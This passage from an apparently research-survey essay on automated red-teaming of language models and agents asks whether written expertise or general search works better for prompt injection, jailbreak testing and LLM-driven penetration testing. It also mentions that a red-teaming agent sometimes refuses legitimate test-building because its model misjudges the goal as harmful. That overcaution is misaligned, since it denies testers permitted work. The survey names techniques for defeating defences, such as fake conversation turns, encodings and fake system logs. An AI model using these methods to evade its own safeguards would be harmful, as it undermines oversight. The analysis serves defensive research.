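3. The gains level off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

The premise that computation is cheap holds better for some testers than for others. Each attempt runs both the attacker and the target, and one sweep of AUTOPI took about 91,000 agent runs. A developer like OpenAI can afford that inside a simulation, but someone testing a hosted product through its public interface probably can't.

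That knowledge helps at first seems clear. AgentVigil, for instance, gained much more on AgentDojo from its collected templates than from fuzzing.

The evidence on the other two premises is mixed. The attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained broke about twice as many AgentDojo scenarios as AUTOPI's catalogue did, as Sutton would predict. But when AUTOPI refined a stock message instead of using its catalogue, it soon stopped finding new techniques.

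The argument is also incomplete for testing, because chess programs have one goal, winning, while testers want to find many kinds of weakness. A search that only maximises success doesn't reward that variety. Developers can add a reward for it, but then a person or program has to define what counts as a different attack.

Unlike the systems in Sutton's examples, a strong LLM has probably already been trained on the public catalogues, so putting them in its prompt may add little.

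### What structure offers

One argument for written knowledge is that it saves attempts. ASPIRE counts 30 combinations of injection place and action tool in AgentDojo's office workspace, so trying ten wordings on each takes 300 runs. If the developer has switched off six of the ten tools, 180 of those runs are pointless, however good the attacker is.

Structure can also direct effort. Google's general attacker did better against Gemini 3.8 Flash when Google confined it to faking conversation turns.

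The remaining argument for structure is that it makes results auditable. After a sweep through a catalogue, a security team can see which techniques the tester tried, whereas if a trained attacker fails, the team learns only that this attacker failed. However, *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) objects that systems that store strategies or attack programs record what worked but leave implicit the conditions that made it work, so a defender can't tell what to repair. PIMiner's failure conditions partly address this.

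As computation gets cheaper, saving attempts becomes a weaker reason to use written expertise. The value of written expertise for auditing falls much less, because it doesn't depend on the attacker being weak.

### Evidence from penetration testing

Network penetration testing has some of the most direct evidence, because researchers there have run the same language model with and without written structure.

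#### A planner alongside an LLM agent

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* describes CheckMate, which divides the work between a planner and language models. The planner records what the test has established and lists the actions whose conditions are met. An LLM picks one, an LLM agent carries it out, and the system translates the result into facts for the planner. People write the actions in advance, including how to call specialised security tools.

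The researchers compared CheckMate with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code had already beaten all the earlier systems in the study on 120 simulated targets. CheckMate opened a working session on 88% of the targets, and the paper reports an improvement of over 20% in success rates. On 20 targets that both systems could break, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes, less than half of Claude Code's cost and time. When the researchers ran each task three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on a quarter of the tasks.

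Some of the gain could come from the tool knowledge in CheckMate's actions rather than from the planning. To check this, the researchers gave Claude Code a searchable database of more than 14,000 tool modules and templates. In another version, they had it keep its plan in a structured file. CheckMate was still cheaper and faster than both. All the versions solved all 20 tasks at least once, so the test measures efficiency and gives little evidence of what each could break.

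The paper doesn't report CheckMate's gain with other models. Claude Code abandoned half-finished attacks and repeatedly scanned the same ports, and CheckMate's planner prevents these mistakes. A stronger model might make fewer of them, which would reduce the gain, but nobody has shown such a reduction.

#### Knowledge bases that mislead

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source penetration testing frameworks, all running on the model DeepSeek v3.2, on 22 web-hacking challenges, with more points for harder challenges. Six frameworks could consult a knowledge base of attack techniques, so the researchers also ran those six without it.

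| Framework | Score with knowledge base | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 |
| XBow-Comp | 77 | 71 |
| CyberStrike | 55 | 61 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 |

Four of the six frameworks did better without the knowledge base. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but Cruiser's 15-point drop with the knowledge base probably isn't. Based on the logs, the cause may be the example passwords in its knowledge base. Cruiser relied on them and got stuck at login pages, but without them it found the right password by trial and error. In other runs, frameworks retrieved advice about the wrong kind of flaw and spent a long time following it. Many runs never consulted the knowledge base.

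CTFSOLVER's four extra points all came from one challenge with a publicly known flaw. CTFSOLVER had a tested exploit script for that flaw in its knowledge base and ran it directly instead of giving the model advice to interpret.

Plain coding agents did well in the same study. Given a terminal and a short prompt, Kimi CLI scored 72 and Claude Code 69, ahead of most of the specialised frameworks. One framework built on Claude Code scored lower than Claude Code alone because its built-in structure hindered the model. It required a Python script for each test, while the plain agent could just send a request and read the reply.

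I wouldn't conclude from Peng and colleagues' results that structure matters less with stronger models. They tried two of the frameworks, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Comp, with other models. CTFSOLVER led by 11 points on DeepSeek v3.2 and by 7 on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested. They describe this as narrowing the gap, but CTFSOLVER led by 19 points on GPT-5.2 and trailed by 10 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

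 These runs also kept the knowledge bases connected, so they don't show whether a stronger model gets more or less out of one.

LuaN1ao's results may help reconcile these findings with CheckMate's. LuaN1ao keeps what it finds in a graph of tasks and causes, and it had the highest score on the hard challenges. Removing its knowledge base raised that score from 15 to 20. A record of what the test has found seems to help, while general advice seems to help only if it suits the target. CheckMate's conditions filter out unsuitable advice, because the planner offers a tool only after finding something the tool applies to.

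#### Plans written by experts

In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested five models on an isolated Windows network, where an intruder with a foothold on one machine had to reach a protected file on another. The models worked in three modes: following an expert's task list, writing their own, or working from the goal alone after mapping the network themselves. An LLM judge checked each task. The table shows tasks completed in the best run.

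| Network scenario and model | Expert's plan | Own plan | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Simpler: Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Simpler: GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Simpler: Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| Simpler: DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | no result |
| Harder: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
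| Harder: Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Harder: GPT-5.1 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 16 |
| Harder: Gemini 3 Pro | 4 of 10 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

Models generally completed a higher share of tasks with the expert's plan, and the gain didn't simply shrink as models got stronger. In the simpler scenario, three models completed the whole intrusion with the plan, but Gemini and DeepSeek did no better with it, apparently because they couldn't carry out the steps. Errors at the company hosting DeepSeek also affected its runs. The plan saved effort too. Sonnet 4.5 finished in 17 minutes with it, but spent 199 minutes and nearly ten times as many tokens without it.

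The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the models divided the work into different numbers of tasks. A model can also succeed without completing every task. Opus 4.5 failed to obtain an administrator's credentials, one of the 20 tasks it had set itself, but reached the protected file by another route. Most importantly, the expert knew this network and wrote down a route through it. The result is therefore evidence that models can follow a good plan, which is much easier to have in a laboratory than in a real test.

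#### An attack graph as memory

dos Santos (2026), in *Thinking in Graphs*, argues that LLM agents lose track of long attacks because they keep everything in one running transcript, and that the models themselves are capable enough. The proposed remedy, ChainGraph, connects a coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to a database of findings, with links for what each finding makes possible. On a synthetic network, a database query returned an eight-step route to the goal. Reading that result took about 98% less text than rereading the whole record.

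That figure compares text lengths, so it would be much the same for a weak model and a strong one. dos Santos calls the measurements illustrative and leaves open how reliably a model can fill in the graph from raw tool output, which is where a weak model would presumably go wrong. The study is a reasonable argument for the design, but not evidence that the graph leads to more successful attacks.

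### From networks to agents

In a penetration test, the attacking program carries out a long chain of steps, and much of the benefit of structure comes from keeping track of them. In an indirect prompt injection test, the attacker often writes a single text and the target carries out the steps, so the attacker has less to track within one attack. Across a whole campaign, the tester still has plenty to track, such as which injection places and tools have been tried, so CheckMate's results give some support to a record like ASPIRE's graph.

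They are much weaker evidence about catalogues of wording. A planner can rule out an exploit when the target doesn't run the software the exploit needs. Nobody can write such conditions for an appeal to urgency, which may fail in one phrasing and work in another. Cruiser's passwords may be the more useful warning, because a strategy library built on one model could likewise hold an attacker back on another.

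These studies also don't settle whether written expertise still helps as attacking models improve. The strongest models they used are well behind today's. Only Mamun and colleagues ran several models both with and without the written knowledge, and they reported only the best run for each. In agent testing, ASPIRE's free-form baseline used a capable model without a graph and never succeeded, but it also had to work with fixed user tasks.

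### The Attacker Moves Second

The best-known test of general methods against LLM defences also included human attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three change the prompt, three train the model to resist attacks, four use a separate classifier as a filter, and two rely on a check supposedly hidden from the attacker.

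There were four kinds of attacker:

- gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations to adjust the attack text
- reinforcement learning
- an evolutionary search, in which an LLM rewrites the more promising attempts
- people, in an online competition with more than 500 participants

For each of the twelve defences, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with the search.

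This is partly a victory for general methods. AgentDojo's stock message never worked on an undefended GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. But the search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries it could make per scenario. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several parallel searches would make better use of a large budget than one long one.

Information about the defence also helped. MELON defends an agent by running it twice. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about the second run. When the researchers gave it full details of how MELON works, it quickly found texts that behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. This result covers only one defence and one model, but it is unusually direct evidence that a written description of the target can improve a generic search.

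#### What did people find?

The human competition and the search overlapped on 29 AgentDojo scenarios, each with a particular defence and model. Between them, the human competitors broke all 29. The search broke 20 (69%) and found no working attack in the other nine.

The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could attempt each scenario and the search ran only once. The search was competitive with individuals. It outperformed two of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, and the third succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search.

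It is harder to tell what knowledge the people had that the search lacked. The search's attacks included encodings, several languages, unusual formats and fake system logs, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among them. They compared people with the search by scenarios and queries, not by technique, so the nine extra scenarios could reflect new ideas, or just better versions of old ones and many more attempts.

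They concluded that evaluating LLM defences is more like computer security, where experts write attacks for a particular system, than like image recognition, where simple algorithms had beaten defences more reliably than people could.

#### Since October 2025

That conclusion is already partly out of date, because GPT-Red has since outperformed the average human entrant in another competition. But the 2025 result was about what a crowd could find together, rather than how well the average entrant did. No later experiment has rerun the 29 scenarios with a current attacker.

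Expertise and search have also become harder to separate. In *Claudini* (2026), LLM agents developed new attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. The agents needed a library of published algorithms as a starting point, but they improved on it without human guidance.

### Agents that operate attack toolkits

Published attacks now come in toolkits such as Promptfoo, Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak. An operator usually has to choose and configure the attacks, and *AJAR* (2026) notes that toolkits such as PyRIT mostly fix the order of an attack's steps in code. An obvious next step is to have an LLM agent choose the attacks.

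*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes such an agent from the security company Dreadnode. It has more than 45 attack methods, 450 transforms (ways of altering a request, such as translating or encoding it) and 130 scorers. The operator states a goal in ordinary language. The agent picks a method, a scorer and some transforms, writes a script that combines them, runs it and reports the results. The operator can then ask for something different.

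If the operator doesn't know where to start, the agent can recommend a method, using the kind of rules of thumb an experienced tester would give a new colleague. For an unfamiliar target, it suggests PAIR or TAP. For a target that resists single messages, it suggests Crescendo, which leads up to the harmful request over a conversation. To find a variety of failures, it suggests Rainbow Teaming.

Other agents choose their strategies differently. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes ARMs, an agent with more than ten strategies for attacking models that handle both images and text. It uses ε-greedy search, which usually picks the strategy with the best record but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. DTap-Red leaves the choice to an LLM, which sees the results of earlier attempts. Chen and colleagues report that DTap-Red typically succeeded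 within two to five rounds in its customer-management environment, and that no single strategy dominated.

#### Is choosing better than a fixed script?

The Dreadnode agent's main test was a jailbreaking exercise against Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. It ran 674 attacks on 68 harmful goals in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%. But only 401 attacks (59.5%) produced full jailbreaks, and another 20 produced partial ones. The 85% matches the 573 attacks that scored at least "low" in severity, and the totals imply that 152 of those were refusals.

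The test also gives little reason to think that the agent's choices mattered. Crescendo and Graph of Attacks with Pruning both reached 100%, with about nine trials per goal, while TAP reached 96% with 25 trials per goal. These rates are presumably shares of goals achieved, since all three are above the overall figure. A fixed script that always ran either of the two better methods would have done at least as well as the agent's mixture. TAP, the weakest of the three, is one of the methods the agent recommends for an unfamiliar target.

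Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't formally compare the agent's choices with an expert's. They cite an earlier analysis in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, but fixed scripts are also automated, so that comparison doesn't isolate the value of the agent's choices. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said that skilled people still do better on novel exploit chains and on new kinds of target with little attack history. A catalogue of past attacks would be least useful in those cases. Dheekonda also said that the agent sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because its underlying model classifies the goal as harmful.

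The time savings are more believable. Setting up hundreds of attacks by hand takes a long time, and an agent that writes the scripts saves that work even if the attacks it chooses are no better than those on a fixed list.

Experiments that include a fixed choice of tool suggest that agents choose poorly without guidance. In one setting, RedEvoAgent's attacker did worse when it chose freely among seven tools than when it always used the best one, and it needed a written skill based on measurements of all seven to match that result. Adding more tools may not help either. Peng and colleagues ran the CyberStrike framework with 30 tools and with 115, and the scores were comparable.

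Comparing these services also depends on how they judge success. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that an agent's reply can appear to comply when the agent never took the action, and that an agent can take an action without the reply showing it. An attacking agent that picks its own scorer from a list of 130 could therefore look better than a fixed script just because it chose a more lenient scorer.
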